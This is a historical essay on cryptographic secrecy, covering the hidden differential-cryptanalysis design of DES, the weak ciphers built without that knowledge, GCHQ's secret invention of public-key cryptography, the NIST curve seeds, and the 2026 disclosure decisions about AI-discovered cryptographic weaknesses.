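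Differential cryptanalysis is hard to use for eavesdropping, judging by the published attacks. An eavesdropper usually cannot choose what the sender encrypts and has to work with known plaintext, which takes far more of it. Even FEAL-8, a Japanese cipher that can be broken with about 128 chosen messages, takes about 2^36 known ones, according to Biham and Shamir. That is 550 billion bytes. A line carrying 9,600 bits a second would need more than 14 years to transmit that much, and the eavesdropper would have to know all of the plaintext.

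An agency could do better if it got text it had chosen into a foreign network, for instance by giving an embassy a document that staff would send home word for word. It might also have had a better version of the attack, since the NSA had at least 16 years to work on it before anyone outside published. So the figures make it doubtful that an agency read large numbers of foreign messages this way, but they don't rule it out.

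The secrecy kept foreign designers ignorant of the attack. Thirteen years after IBM hardened DES, researchers at a large telephone company published a cipher with almost no resistance to it. This was a success for the NSA, at least if any foreign ministry used ciphers that weak, but a loss for anyone who trusted the company's cipher.

### FEAL

The company was Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), and the cipher was FEAL, the Fast Data Encipherment Algorithm, which Akihiro Shimizu and Shoji Miyaguchi presented in 1987. Like DES, FEAL encrypts 64-bit blocks in rounds, but its designers left out lookup tables so that it would run fast on the small processors of the time. Den Boer's *Cryptanalysis of F.E.A.L* mentions another motive, to avoid discussions about random tables. He does not say which discussions, but the obvious example was the long argument over the DES S-boxes. If he meant that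 argument, distrust of IBM's unexplained tables helped persuade other designers to leave out the component that made DES strong.

In place of a table, FEAL adds two bytes, x and y:

S(x, y) = Rot2(x + y + i mod 256)

Here i is 0 or 1, "mod 256" means that any carry beyond eight bits is dropped, and Rot2 rotates the result two places to the left. Addition is not linear with respect to XOR, so FEAL's designers had reason to think it could serve as an S-box. But it has a weakness at the top bit of each byte, which is worth 128. For example, 3 and 5 add up to 8. Flipping the top bit of both gives 131 and 133, which add up to 264, and 264 mod 256 is also 8. Flipping both top bits leaves the output unchanged for every pair of values. Flipping only one of them changes exactly one bit of the output, and it is always the same bit.

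An attacker who follows differences through FEAL can sometimes predict them with certainty, whereas IBM had designed DES so that a prediction at any active S-box would be right at most one time in four. *Differential Cryptanalysis of Feal and N-Hash* (Biham and Shamir, 1991) describes a six-round pattern for FEAL that holds with probability 1/128. The best six-round pattern for DES holds with a probability of about one in a million.

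The original version had four rounds. Den Boer described some of its vulnerabilities informally at a conference in the summer of 1987, and NTT doubled the number of rounds to eight. His full attack on the four-round version needed at most 10,000 chosen plaintexts. He was not impressed by the designers' argument that eight rounds were secure because four statistical measurements came out close to their theoretical values, since they had said the same about four rounds.

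Murphy (1990), in *The Cryptanalysis of FEAL-4 with 20 Chosen Plaintexts*, reduced the number of chosen plaintexts needed for the attack to 20, or as few as four with more computing. The program found most keys in under an hour on a modest workstation, and needed up to four hours for the rest. Coppersmith describes this as an attack on the eight-round version, but Murphy's paper attacks the four-round one. NTT had meant FEAL-4 only for checking that data had not changed, or for situations where attackers could not obtain plaintexts. Murphy replied that users might keep 10,000 chosen messages out of their system, but hardly 20.

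FEAL-8, the standard version, lasted little longer. Biham and Shamir broke it with 2,000 chosen plaintexts in under two minutes on a personal computer. NTT responded with FEAL-N, which lets the user choose any even number of rounds, and FEAL-NX, which has a 128-bit key. The longer key made no difference because the attack recovers each round's key material directly.

| Version | Rounds | Year of publication | Chosen plaintexts needed |
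|---|---|---|---|
| FEAL-4 | 4 | 1988 | Up to 10,000 |
| FEAL-4 | 4 | 1990 | 20, or as few as 4 |
| FEAL-8 | 8 | 1991 | 2,000 |
| FEAL-8 | 8 | 1993 | About 128 |
| FEAL-N | 16 | 1993 | 2^29 |
| FEAL-N | 24 | 1993 | 2^45 |
| FEAL-N | 31 | 1993 | 2^63 |

The 128 messages in the fourth row total about a thousand bytes. By these figures, FEAL needs between 24 and 28 rounds to resist the attack as well as DES does with 16, which loses much of the speed its designers wanted.

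### Other ciphers designed without the secret

GDES shows that copying the S-boxes was not enough to make a cipher secure without knowing the rules behind their design. Its designer, Ingrid Schaumüller-Bichl, wanted to speed up DES. She kept IBM's function f and all 16 rounds but applied them to a larger block, divided into more than two parts, and believed she had done so without weakening the cipher. Biham and Shamir broke GDES with six encryptions in a fifth of a second. IBM had balanced the S-boxes, the permutation and the number of rounds against one another, and the published standard contained no warning that changing the structure would upset that balance.

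Ralph Merkle of Xerox had noticed the gap. In 1989 he designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a hash function, Snefru. Gilmore (1989) made his paper public in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*. According to Gilmore, the NSA had threatened to take its business away from Xerox if the company published the work, and Xerox then stopped Merkle from submitting it to a journal. Gilmore's account is second-hand, from a telephone call with Merkle, and does not explain what the NSA objected to.

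Merkle wrote that he saw no particular reason to suspect a trapdoor in DES, but that the criteria for its S-boxes should be explicit, to quiet such worries and let others consider the criteria properly. Without them, he had to devise his own. He used larger tables, which turn one byte into 32 bits, and required any change in the input byte to change all four output bytes, a sensible rule and in one respect stricter than IBM's. But his ciphers look up only one byte per round, so a difference elsewhere in the block passes through several rounds without entering a table. Merkle expected users to choose 16, 24 or 32 rounds. Biham and Shamir broke Khafre with 16 rounds in about an hour on a personal computer, using some 1,500 encryptions; with 24 rounds, they needed 2^53. They broke the two-pass version of Snefru, for which there was a $1,000 reward, in three minutes.

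Some ciphers held up better. Biham and Shamir's differential attack on LOKI, a 16-round cipher similar to DES, was faster than exhaustive search only on versions with up to eleven rounds, though they found other faults in the cipher. They made progress against four of REDOC-II's ten rounds.

IBM adapted DES from Lucifer, an earlier cipher designed partly by the same people. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round variant of Lucifer with 24 pairs of messages and about two million steps, but they needed about 16,000 messages to break eight rounds of DES, even though DES has a much shorter key. The difference is probably due to the designers' knowledge of the attack, since their ability can hardly account for it.

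The only harm these attacks show is that the ciphers were weak, since none came with a report of stolen money or intercepted letters. Some of that weakness would have existed without the secrecy, because designers make mistakes even when an attack is public. But the secrecy contributed to it by leaving even careful designers with no way to test a cipher against this method until 1990.

### How outsiders found the attack

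The open discovery began with FEAL. Walter Fumy pointed out at the 1987 conference that one of its components did not mix its input as thoroughly as the designers had said. Den Boer thanks Fumy and David Chaum, another cryptographer, for a "challenging remark" that prompted his investigation. Den Boer kept the XOR of the two halves of the message constant, which turned several unknown values inside the cipher into constants, and then watched how a single output bit behaved as he varied the rest. Coppersmith recognised some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis in this method, because it compares the encryptions of related messages.

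Biham and Shamir started working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988, and write that FEAL "motivated the first version of our attack". Merkle's Snefru led them to extend the attack to hash functions. In *Linear Cryptanalysis of FEAL 8X* (2014), Carmeli and Biham credit FEAL with inspiring linear cryptanalysis as well.

It makes sense that the method came to light on a weak cipher. IBM's designers had made the useful differences in DES so improbable that an analyst who did not already know what to look for would see very little. In FEAL, some differences always survive, and an analyst can notice them by comparing a few dozen pairs of encryptions. IBM's tables thus hid the attack well inside DES, but withholding the design rules left other people free to publish ciphers that exposed it, which helped end the secrecy after sixteen years.

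In August 1990 Shamir explained the method at Crypto '90, the main American cryptography conference. Within days, Gilmore (1990) concluded in *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"* that the designers of DES knew about this attack or this class of attacks. He reasoned that the attack beat exhaustive search against 15 rounds but not against the 16 that DES has, and that almost any change to the cipher made it weaker. The first reason became weaker when Biham and Shamir extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but the second was sound. Gilmore allowed that the designers might have followed other rules that happened to defeat the attack, but Coppersmith confirmed his main guess two years later. Once the attack was public, people could see from the tables in DES that IBM had designed them to resist it.

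### Trapdoor or hidden strength

Before 1990, outsiders could not see DES's defence against differential cryptanalysis, and many took the designers' silence as a sign of a trapdoor. The evidence supports Coppersmith's later explanation that the silence hid strengths, but their suspicion was not unreasonable.

Suppose, for illustration, an observer thinks that out of 100 designers, 80 have nothing to hide, 10 are protecting a strength and 10 are protecting a trapdoor. Designers with a secret always refuse to explain their choices. A quarter of those with nothing to hide also fail to explain, perhaps from habit or because the notes are lost. Of the 40 designers who give no explanation, 20 have nothing to hide, 10 are protecting a strength and 10 are protecting a trapdoor. Silence therefore raises the probability of a trapdoor from 10 to 25 percent, and it raises the probability of a hidden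 strength by the same amount. The observer has good reason to worry but cannot tell from the silence which secret is more likely.

DES turned out to be a case of hidden strength. Two later sets of unexplained numbers, both from the NSA, turned out differently.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random-number generator that NIST standardised in the 2000s. Programs use such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The standard came with two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Someone who picks the points can arrange to know a secret number that links them, and can then calculate the generator's future output from a short stretch of its past output. The points look ordinary to everyone else. In this case the suspicion was correct. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states flatly that the NSA put in a backdoor, and considers this a good reason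 to have doubted the agency's other constants.

Those other constants belonged to the curves that NIST published in 2000, including P-256 and P-384, which secure much of the web. To make such a curve, the designer picks an arbitrary number, called the seed, and puts it through SHA-1. The result fixes one of the curve's coefficients. Nobody can run SHA-1 backwards, so the designer cannot choose a curve first and then find a seed for it. But they can try many seeds and keep one whose curve has a weakness only they know about. Trust in the curve therefore depends on how the seed was chosen, and the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation.

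The accepted story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had just announced a reward for finding the sentence when *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) relayed the argument that finding it would severely undermine the backdoor theory, even for people who knew no curve mathematics.

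Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the origin of the seeds in under half an hour in October 2026. The NSA's program had started drand48, an ordinary random-number generator, from the time on the computer's clock, rather than deriving the seeds from a sentence. It then took the output 20 bytes at a time and tried each piece as a seed until it got a valid curve. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. For P-256, the clock time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd candidate.

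It is still odd that about half of the seeds that pass the known tests never appeared in the standard. Valsorda allows for this by generously assuming that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, about 63 million of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, which gives roughly a billion (2^30) choices. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way of planting a weak curve that needed about 2^70. A hidden class of weak curves would have to be fairly common for a billion tries to hit it, and the more common it was, the more likely outsiders were to have found it in 25 years of study. The finding clears the choice of these particular curves, but it doesn't show whether elliptic curves in general have an undiscovered weakness.

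So the NSA had nothing to hide about the seeds, but for 26 years nobody could show this. Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound systems, and gives this as one reason for offering the reward. A note in 1997 saying that the seeds came from drand48 and the clock could have avoided this without revealing anything useful to anyone, whereas IBM could not have explained DES's rule S-8 without pointing towards the attack.

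### Weighing the two sides

The case for secrecy rests partly on how long it lasted. Sixteen years is a long lead in any technical field, and in 1976 few people outside the NSA could have ended it. But the value of the lead depends on how it was used, and the record doesn't show that. The number of rivals also grew. By 1990 den Boer was working in Amsterdam, Murphy in Egham in England, Biham and Shamir in Rehovot, and the FEAL team in Japan, and no understanding between the NSA and IBM bound any of them.

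People who wrote their own encryption functions needed the DES design criteria. Users of DES had little practical use for them, because DES was a fixed standard that they did not need to understand and nobody was going to alter. Defenders of the secrecy would therefore have a strong argument if everyone had used DES. According to Johnson's history, the NSA did hope that DES would drive out its competitors. It largely could in hardware, but it was too slow in software. Merkle reported in 1989 that the popular commercial packages for personal computers offered their own encryption function alongside DES, because DES often took 50 to 100 times as long.

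On the other side, Stanford Magazine describes a memo in which Hellman argued that inadequate commercial cryptography was a threat to national security. By that argument, the harm from weak civilian ciphers has to be weighed against the loss of intelligence, and FEAL, GDES and Khafre are evidence that he was right to expect such ciphers. The best reply is that publishing a rule does not make people follow it. *DES strength against attacks*, a message sent to an internet mailing list in 1994, four years after differential cryptanalysis became public, mentions a cipher that someone had just broken with 2^18 ciphertexts. Its inventor had not specified which of two kinds of shift operation to use, and chose one arbitrarily when different compilers gave different results. He did not know that the other would have made the cipher far weaker.

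Openness might also have exposed gaps in the criteria, but linear cryptanalysis is weak evidence for this. The gap it exploits was visible in the published tables from 1975, and Matsui found his attack before the criteria came out, so outsiders did not need the criteria to find it. The gap also did DES little practical harm.

The evidence is too uneven to say confidently whether the secrecy did more good than harm. Broken ciphers appear in conference proceedings, while successful code breaking stays classified, so the harm would look larger than the good even if it were not. We can still judge how the balance shifted. Of the broken ciphers described here, only Lucifer existed before DES, so publishing the attack in 1977 would have warned the designers of all the others in time. It would have endangered few civilian users, because there was little civilian cryptography to attack, and the harm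 would have fallen almost entirely on the NSA's code breakers. Each new cipher after that increased both the number of people disclosure would endanger and the number secrecy would leave exposed.

By the end of 1987 the case for complete silence was weak. Den Boer had shown in public that FEAL was vulnerable, the ideas were in circulation, and NTT was about to rely on the eight-round version, FEAL-8. Further silence kept the technique secret for at most three more years. The NSA could also have recommended extra rounds, which would have revealed far less than publishing the criteria. Biham and Shamir's attack on FEAL is faster than exhaustive search only up to 31 rounds, so 32 would have been enough, at a quarter of the speed of FEAL-8.

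## The secrecy around public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, also kept a cryptographic discovery secret in the 1970s, though it was not an attack. Three of its staff, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, invented public-key cryptography, which does not need a shared secret key. American researchers published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ did not disclose its own work until December 1997. The three men worked on protecting communications, though GCHQ, like the NSA, also reads foreign messages.

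### Ellis's tables

In the 1960s a sender and receiver had to share a secret key before they could use a cipher, so armies had to deliver keys by hand, guard them and destroy them after use. Cocks recalls in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that the cost of handling keys rose as radios spread to lower military ranks. In early 1969 the military asked Ellis to look into the problem, according to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999).

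Ellis assumed, like everyone else, that secret messages require a shared secret. He changed his mind when he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. It proposed that the receiver of a telephone call add noise to the line and then subtract it from the signal that arrived. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the sender would need no secret because the receiver was doing part of the encryption.

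Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, carried the idea over to digital messages. He called it non-secret encryption and imagined three enormous lookup tables that anyone could own:

1. The receiver picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table, and sends the result, x.
2. The sender looks up x and the message m together in the second table, and sends back the result, z.
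3. The receiver looks up k and z in the third table and finds m.

The entries of the first table are in random order, so an eavesdropper who sees x can find k only by searching the table. If k has 100 bits, they may have to search up to 2^100 entries. The third table is possible because whoever fills it in can write the correct m in every position.

Ellis saw that this might look like cheating, since it denies the eavesdropper 2^100 trials but allows the users a table with 2^200 entries. He replied that nobody would build the tables. Every cipher machine is equivalent to some table, so if suitable tables can exist without contradiction, a compact machine that behaves like them may exist too. This disposed of the belief that such a machine was impossible, but it did not show how to build one. Cocks (2008) recounts in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* that GCHQ's chief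 mathematician could find no objection in principle, but no way to do it either. Several studies over the next three years produced nothing useful.

### Cocks's scheme

Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 with a background in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor described Ellis's problem to him, and he told Singh that he solved it in no more than half an hour. He needed an operation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and chose the multiplication of two prime numbers. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, sets out the method, in which "mod" means the remainder after division:

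1. The receiver picks two large primes, p and q, and sends their product, n. Neither prime may divide the other minus one.
2. The sender encrypts a message m, a number smaller than n, as c = m^n mod n.
3. The receiver finds a number p′ for which p × p′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q − 1, and a number q′ for which q × q′ leaves 1 when divided by p − 1.
4. The receiver calculates c^p′ mod q and c^q′ mod p. These are the remainders of m after division by q and by p, and together they determine m.

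If p = 5 and q = 7, then n = 35. To send the message 2, the sender calculates 2^35, which is 34,359,738,368, and divides by 35. The remainder is 18.

The receiver needs p′ = 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 leaves 1 when divided by 6, and q′ = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 leaves 1 when divided by 4. Then

18^5 mod 7 = 2

18^3 mod 5 = 2

The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both divisions is 2. If the remainders had been 5 and 2, the message would have been 12.

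The method works because the remainders of a number's successive powers, after division by 7, repeat every six steps. The 35th power therefore leaves the same remainder as the 5th. Raising that to the 5th power gives the 25th, which leaves the same remainder as the 1st power, the message itself. The receiver knows the cycle has six steps only because they know the prime 7. An eavesdropper sees the public key 35 and the encrypted message 18, and has to factor 35 first. Factoring 35 is trivial, but the best factoring method Cocks considered took about n^(1/4) steps, or 10^50 for a 200-digit number.

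Anyone can encrypt under this scheme, so an eavesdropper can guess a likely message, encrypt it, and check whether the result is 18. Ellis foresaw this in 1970 and advised padding standard phrases with random material.

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, is nearly the same as Cocks's method. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, an internal account from 1987, calls the differences superficial. An RSA receiver publishes a second number, e, and the sender calculates m^e mod n, whereas Cocks always used n as the exponent. With the primes 5 and 7, the receiver could choose e = 5. The message 2 then becomes 2^5 = 32, and the receiver recovers it as 32^5 mod 35. When n has hundreds of digits, a small e greatly reduces the sender's work. Cocks's two separate calculations reduce the receiver's work, and users of RSA later adopted them too.

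### Williamson's key exchange

Williamson had been at school with Cocks and joined GCHQ soon after him. He did not believe the scheme could work, and spent five hours at home, against the rules, trying to find a flaw. He found another method instead. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a method in which the message makes three trips. The sender encrypts it, the receiver encrypts it again, the sender removes the first layer, and the receiver removes the second.

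He then thought of something simpler, which Cocks dates to the autumn of 1974. In ordinary arithmetic, it works like this. Two people agree openly on the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2^3 mod 11, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2^4 mod 11, which is 5. The first person raises 5 to the power of 3, the second raises 8 to the power of 4, and both get a remainder of 4 when they divide by 11. They can use 4 as a key, although neither of them sent it. An eavesdropper would have to work out which power of 2 gives 8 or 5, and nobody knew a quick way to do that with very large numbers.

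Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in November 1976, and it usually bears their names. Singh adds Ralph Merkle's.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 |
| A working scheme based on factoring | November 1973 | April 1977 |
| Key exchange | Autumn 1974, in a paper dated August 1976 | November 1976 |
| Digital signatures | Absent from the released papers on the invention | 1976 |

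The middle column relies heavily on GCHQ's own account. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports a complaint by Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, that the agency had released only retyped papers and would not provide the originals. GCHQ later published scans of Ellis's report and Cocks's note, and a contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange who compared them with the typed versions found only differences in layout and a few copying errors. An NSA memorandum of 15 October 1976, described by Bomgardner, also supports GCHQ's account. In it, Andrew Arenth traces the key exchange idea to a top-secret paper Williamson wrote in 1974. Diffie accepts that the British reached the idea independently. Together, this evidence supports GCHQ's claim to priority about as well as can be expected for a secret agency.

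Arenth's memorandum also records that Ellis misjudged how close Diffie and Hellman were to a working method. Their first paper, in June 1976, had the concept but no way of making it work. Ellis read it and wrote in July that they had little idea how to find one, but they had found one by August. Hardly anyone was better placed to judge their progress, since Ellis already knew two methods and had watched his own colleagues struggle for three years.

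### Why GCHQ kept it secret

The best-documented reason for the secrecy is ordinary policy. The original of Ellis's 1970 report is stamped SECRET. In his 1987 history, he explains that most scientists gain by publishing, but that the full value of cryptography is "realised by minimising the information available to potential adversaries". He adds that agencies normally release such work only for historical accuracy, and only once further secrecy clearly brings no benefit. Under that policy, the invention would stay secret unless someone had a reason to publish it, and the papers of 1970 to 1976 do not discuss publication.

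The first known attempt to make GCHQ's work public came in 1976, when Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent. According to Singh's interviews, Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public and block the patent, but his managers refused. They had earlier decided against seeking their own patent because an application would have revealed the details and it was far from clear that anyone could patent a mathematical method.

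The inventors also recorded doubts about security. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove that his method was hard to break. He noted that nobody had such a proof for ordinary ciphers either, but the lack of one still worried him. He offered this as an excuse for writing up his work so late, not as grounds for secrecy, and if anything the doubts were a reason to consult more mathematicians.

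GCHQ had little practical use for the invention either. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says that the agency thought seriously about building it and concluded, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and still been very slow, although its purpose was to save money. Williamson was more optimistic. He estimated, with a good deal of guesswork, that two minicomputers could agree on 1,600 bits of key, enough for 28 DES keys, in about five minutes, and he thought existing technology was good enough. Whichever of them was right, the cost explains why GCHQ did not use the invention. It does not explain why GCHQ kept it secret, since the agency would have lost little by publishing something it could not use.

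Protecting GCHQ's eavesdropping is the most obvious motive for the secrecy, but the least documented. Ellis's phrase about potential adversaries comes closest to stating it. Only the Americans expressed this fear explicitly, and only after public-key cryptography had been published, when Robert Kibler warned in 1979 that public-key products threatened the NSA's eavesdropping. LinuxSecurity summarises an interview in which Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist, Ralph Benjamin, give another reason, which was to hide how closely GCHQ worked with the NSA. This account is second-hand, and it is hard to see how a British paper on prime numbers would have revealed that relationship.

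None of these reasons explains the last twenty years of secrecy well. Once RSA was public, only the history remained secret. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis, told Singh that GCHQ considered disclosing the work in 1984 because it wanted customers outside the military and the diplomatic service. Management became too nervous to go ahead after the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* dates the abandoned announcement to 1987. GCHQ released the story because Cocks was due to give a public talk on a newer public-key idea in December 1997, and it expected the audience to ask about his earlier work. Ellis died on 25 November, the month before the talk.

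### Knowledge that helps rivals

A reader of IBM's design criteria for DES could have learned how to break other people's ciphers. Cocks's note helps a reader protect messages but does not help them read anyone else's. Non-secret encryption therefore easily passes the test for a separable finding, because there was no offensive knowledge behind it to hide.

Publishing public-key cryptography was still a risk for GCHQ, because a foreign ministry could use the method as easily as the British army could. Knowledge can be dangerous to release because it reveals an attack or because it helps rivals. The DES design criteria would have done both, whereas public-key cryptography could help rivals but revealed no attack.

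Half-measures such as IBM's unexplained S-boxes, or a recommendation of extra rounds, can protect people from an attack without revealing it. Public-key cryptography allows no such separation, because the same property protects both a bank and an embassy. A chip with a secret design would not have helped much either, because strangers can only write to each other securely if they all know the method. GCHQ could choose whom to tell, and it told its intelligence allies. Otherwise, it could only choose when to make the method public.

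The balance is also different because GCHQ would have had to compare the foreign messages it could no longer read after publication with the British and allied messages that would become safer. It had no vulnerable systems to count or repairs to wait for. In 1973 both numbers of messages were probably small. Cocks dates the first commercial public-key products to about 1985, so for a decade neither banks nor foreign ministries could have bought one. Secrecy in those first few years may therefore have preserved very little intelligence.

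### The costs

GCHQ got no patent, and in 1996 the company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million. A patent would have required publication, so the agency could not have both made money from a patent and kept the work secret. The inventors went without credit for 25 years, and some of it then went to the wrong person. Ellis complained in 1987 that colleagues kept crediting him with Williamson's key exchange, and NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a 2021 tribute, also credits him with Cocks's factoring scheme.

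More seriously, the GCHQ papers on the invention never mention digital signatures. A signature uses the same mathematics in reverse. Suppose the number 18 stands for a document. Only someone who knows the factors of 35 can easily find the number, 2, whose 35th power leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 35. Anyone can check the result, so the 2 serves as a signature. Cocks's scheme could have produced it in 1973. Diffie came to the idea from civilian life. He told Communications of the ACM that in 1970 he had begun to think about electronic offices, and about what could replace a paper signature when anyone can copy a digital document exactly.

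The omission weakened GCHQ's own invention. An impostor can pose as the receiver, send the sender a product of the impostor's own primes, and read the reply. Ellis had noticed in 1970 that an interceptor could succeed by posing as the receiver and keeping the real one out. In a December 1977 note quoted by the Stack Exchange contributor, he wrote that many people feared this danger might make non-secret encryption unusable. Signatures offer a remedy, since someone both sides trust can sign a statement of which number belongs to whom. Cocks's slides are terse, but in them he seems to credit Diffie and Hellman's first paper with showing Ellis a solution.

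In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) concludes that GCHQ discovered the mathematics but "never understood its significance". He argues that because armies hand out keys through a chain of command and soldiers rarely need to write to strangers, the British saw neither a solution to key management nor the use of signatures. He is wrong about key management, since the cost of keys was the reason for the work and Ellis's 1970 report describes the remote setting of keys as a very profitable use. The released papers support his claim about signatures.

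Ellis may have agreed that the outsiders had gone further. Diffie had heard a rumour about the British work and visited him in 1982. In Singh's account, Diffie asked Ellis how he had invented public-key cryptography, and Ellis whispered, "you people did much more with it than we did." But Ellis wrote in a classified memorandum, which Bomgardner quotes, that he replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Ellis had good reason to assure his employers that he had given nothing away, and Singh's account was published seventeen years after the meeting, so it is uncertain whether Ellis made the famous remark.

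Campbell argues that the secrecy made the world more dangerous. An American designer of equipment for verifying arms-control treaties first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and began work at once, and by 1986 there were devices using RSA around a Soviet nuclear test site. But secrecy delayed the factoring scheme by less than three and a half years, and GCHQ had no digital signature scheme to publish, so an earlier release could have helped only by prompting someone else to think of signatures sooner.

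The loss of outside scrutiny is easier to demonstrate. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he lacked the background to follow new work on the difficulty of calculating functions, and asked whether anyone could find a flaw in one of his shortcuts. Once the subject was public, researchers answered such questions. Merkle and Hellman published a public-key scheme of a different type, which nobody at GCHQ had anticipated, and Shamir showed in 1982 how to break it. Others found that RSA can fail if the exponents are too small, or if an attacker can time the calculations. In 1984 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a scheme with a proof that breaking it is as hard as solving a particular problem in number theory. They did not prove that the problem itself is hard, but their result was much closer to the assurance Williamson had wanted than anything in the GCHQ papers.

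## The weaknesses AI models found in 2026

In 2026 AI models began to find cryptographic attacks that human experts had missed. The companies that built the models had to choose between publishing and keeping quiet, as IBM and GCHQ had in the 1970s. In July Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two attacks in full. By December Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the methods.

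### Two attacks published in full

The July attacks were on HAWK and on a shortened version of AES. HAWK is a post-quantum digital signature scheme that its designers had submitted to NIST as a possible standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview worked on HAWK with one researcher, who did not specialise in this kind of cryptography. In about 60 hours, and for about $100,000 in usage, the model found an attack that effectively halves the length of the key. The attack needs 2^38 steps to break the smallest version, about 67 million times fewer than the 2^64 that cryptographers had thought necessary. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security, which removes much of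 its appeal.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) replaced DES. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and the attack covers seven, just as Biham and Shamir first attacked shortened versions of DES. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack on seven rounds, but it needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. That is far more than the 2^47 needed for the differential attack on DES, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

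Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and gave advance copies of its results to the US government and other companies. On 28 July it released a full paper on each attack, working code for the one on HAWK, and the model's written reasoning from when it found the main idea for the AES attack. It also published the short messages a researcher had used to get the model to keep trying, because its early replies had been that nobody could improve on the known attacks. The release therefore gave other laboratories some information about how to get such results from a model, as well as the results themselves.

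Publishing the attacks put no users at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the full AES was unaffected. NIST runs its competitions in public so that people can find such flaws before anyone depends on a method. Outside checking was also useful to Anthropic. The model took a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

Anthropic ended its July article by asking how researchers should react if a model found an attack that could do immediate damage. It proposed that universities, governments and industry work out the answer together.

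### From 30 November to 8 December

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. This result began the events of December but turned out to be a distraction. Two days later, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that a group of independent cryptographers had found that the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

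On 2 December, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which handle the government's classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but named neither the companies nor the systems. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's cybersecurity agency said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the advice. In an interview that day for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the mathematical cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

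NIST posted a short statement on 3 December. The next day, Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures. He also described conflicting advice from people who might have inside knowledge. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves had problems. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. By 4 December, according to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Prince had retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

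The first report of a pause also appeared on 4 December. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay of 8 December, Grubbs (2026) credits it to the *Financial Times*, which reported that the NSA had asked the leading AI laboratories to pause their cryptographic investigations and leave further work to small teams cooperating with the agency.

On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies wrote that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the result of 30 November. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause.

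**6 December.** In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote for Axios that the government and the laboratories had been talking privately since the summer. By his account, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The laboratories had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also wrote that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them had.

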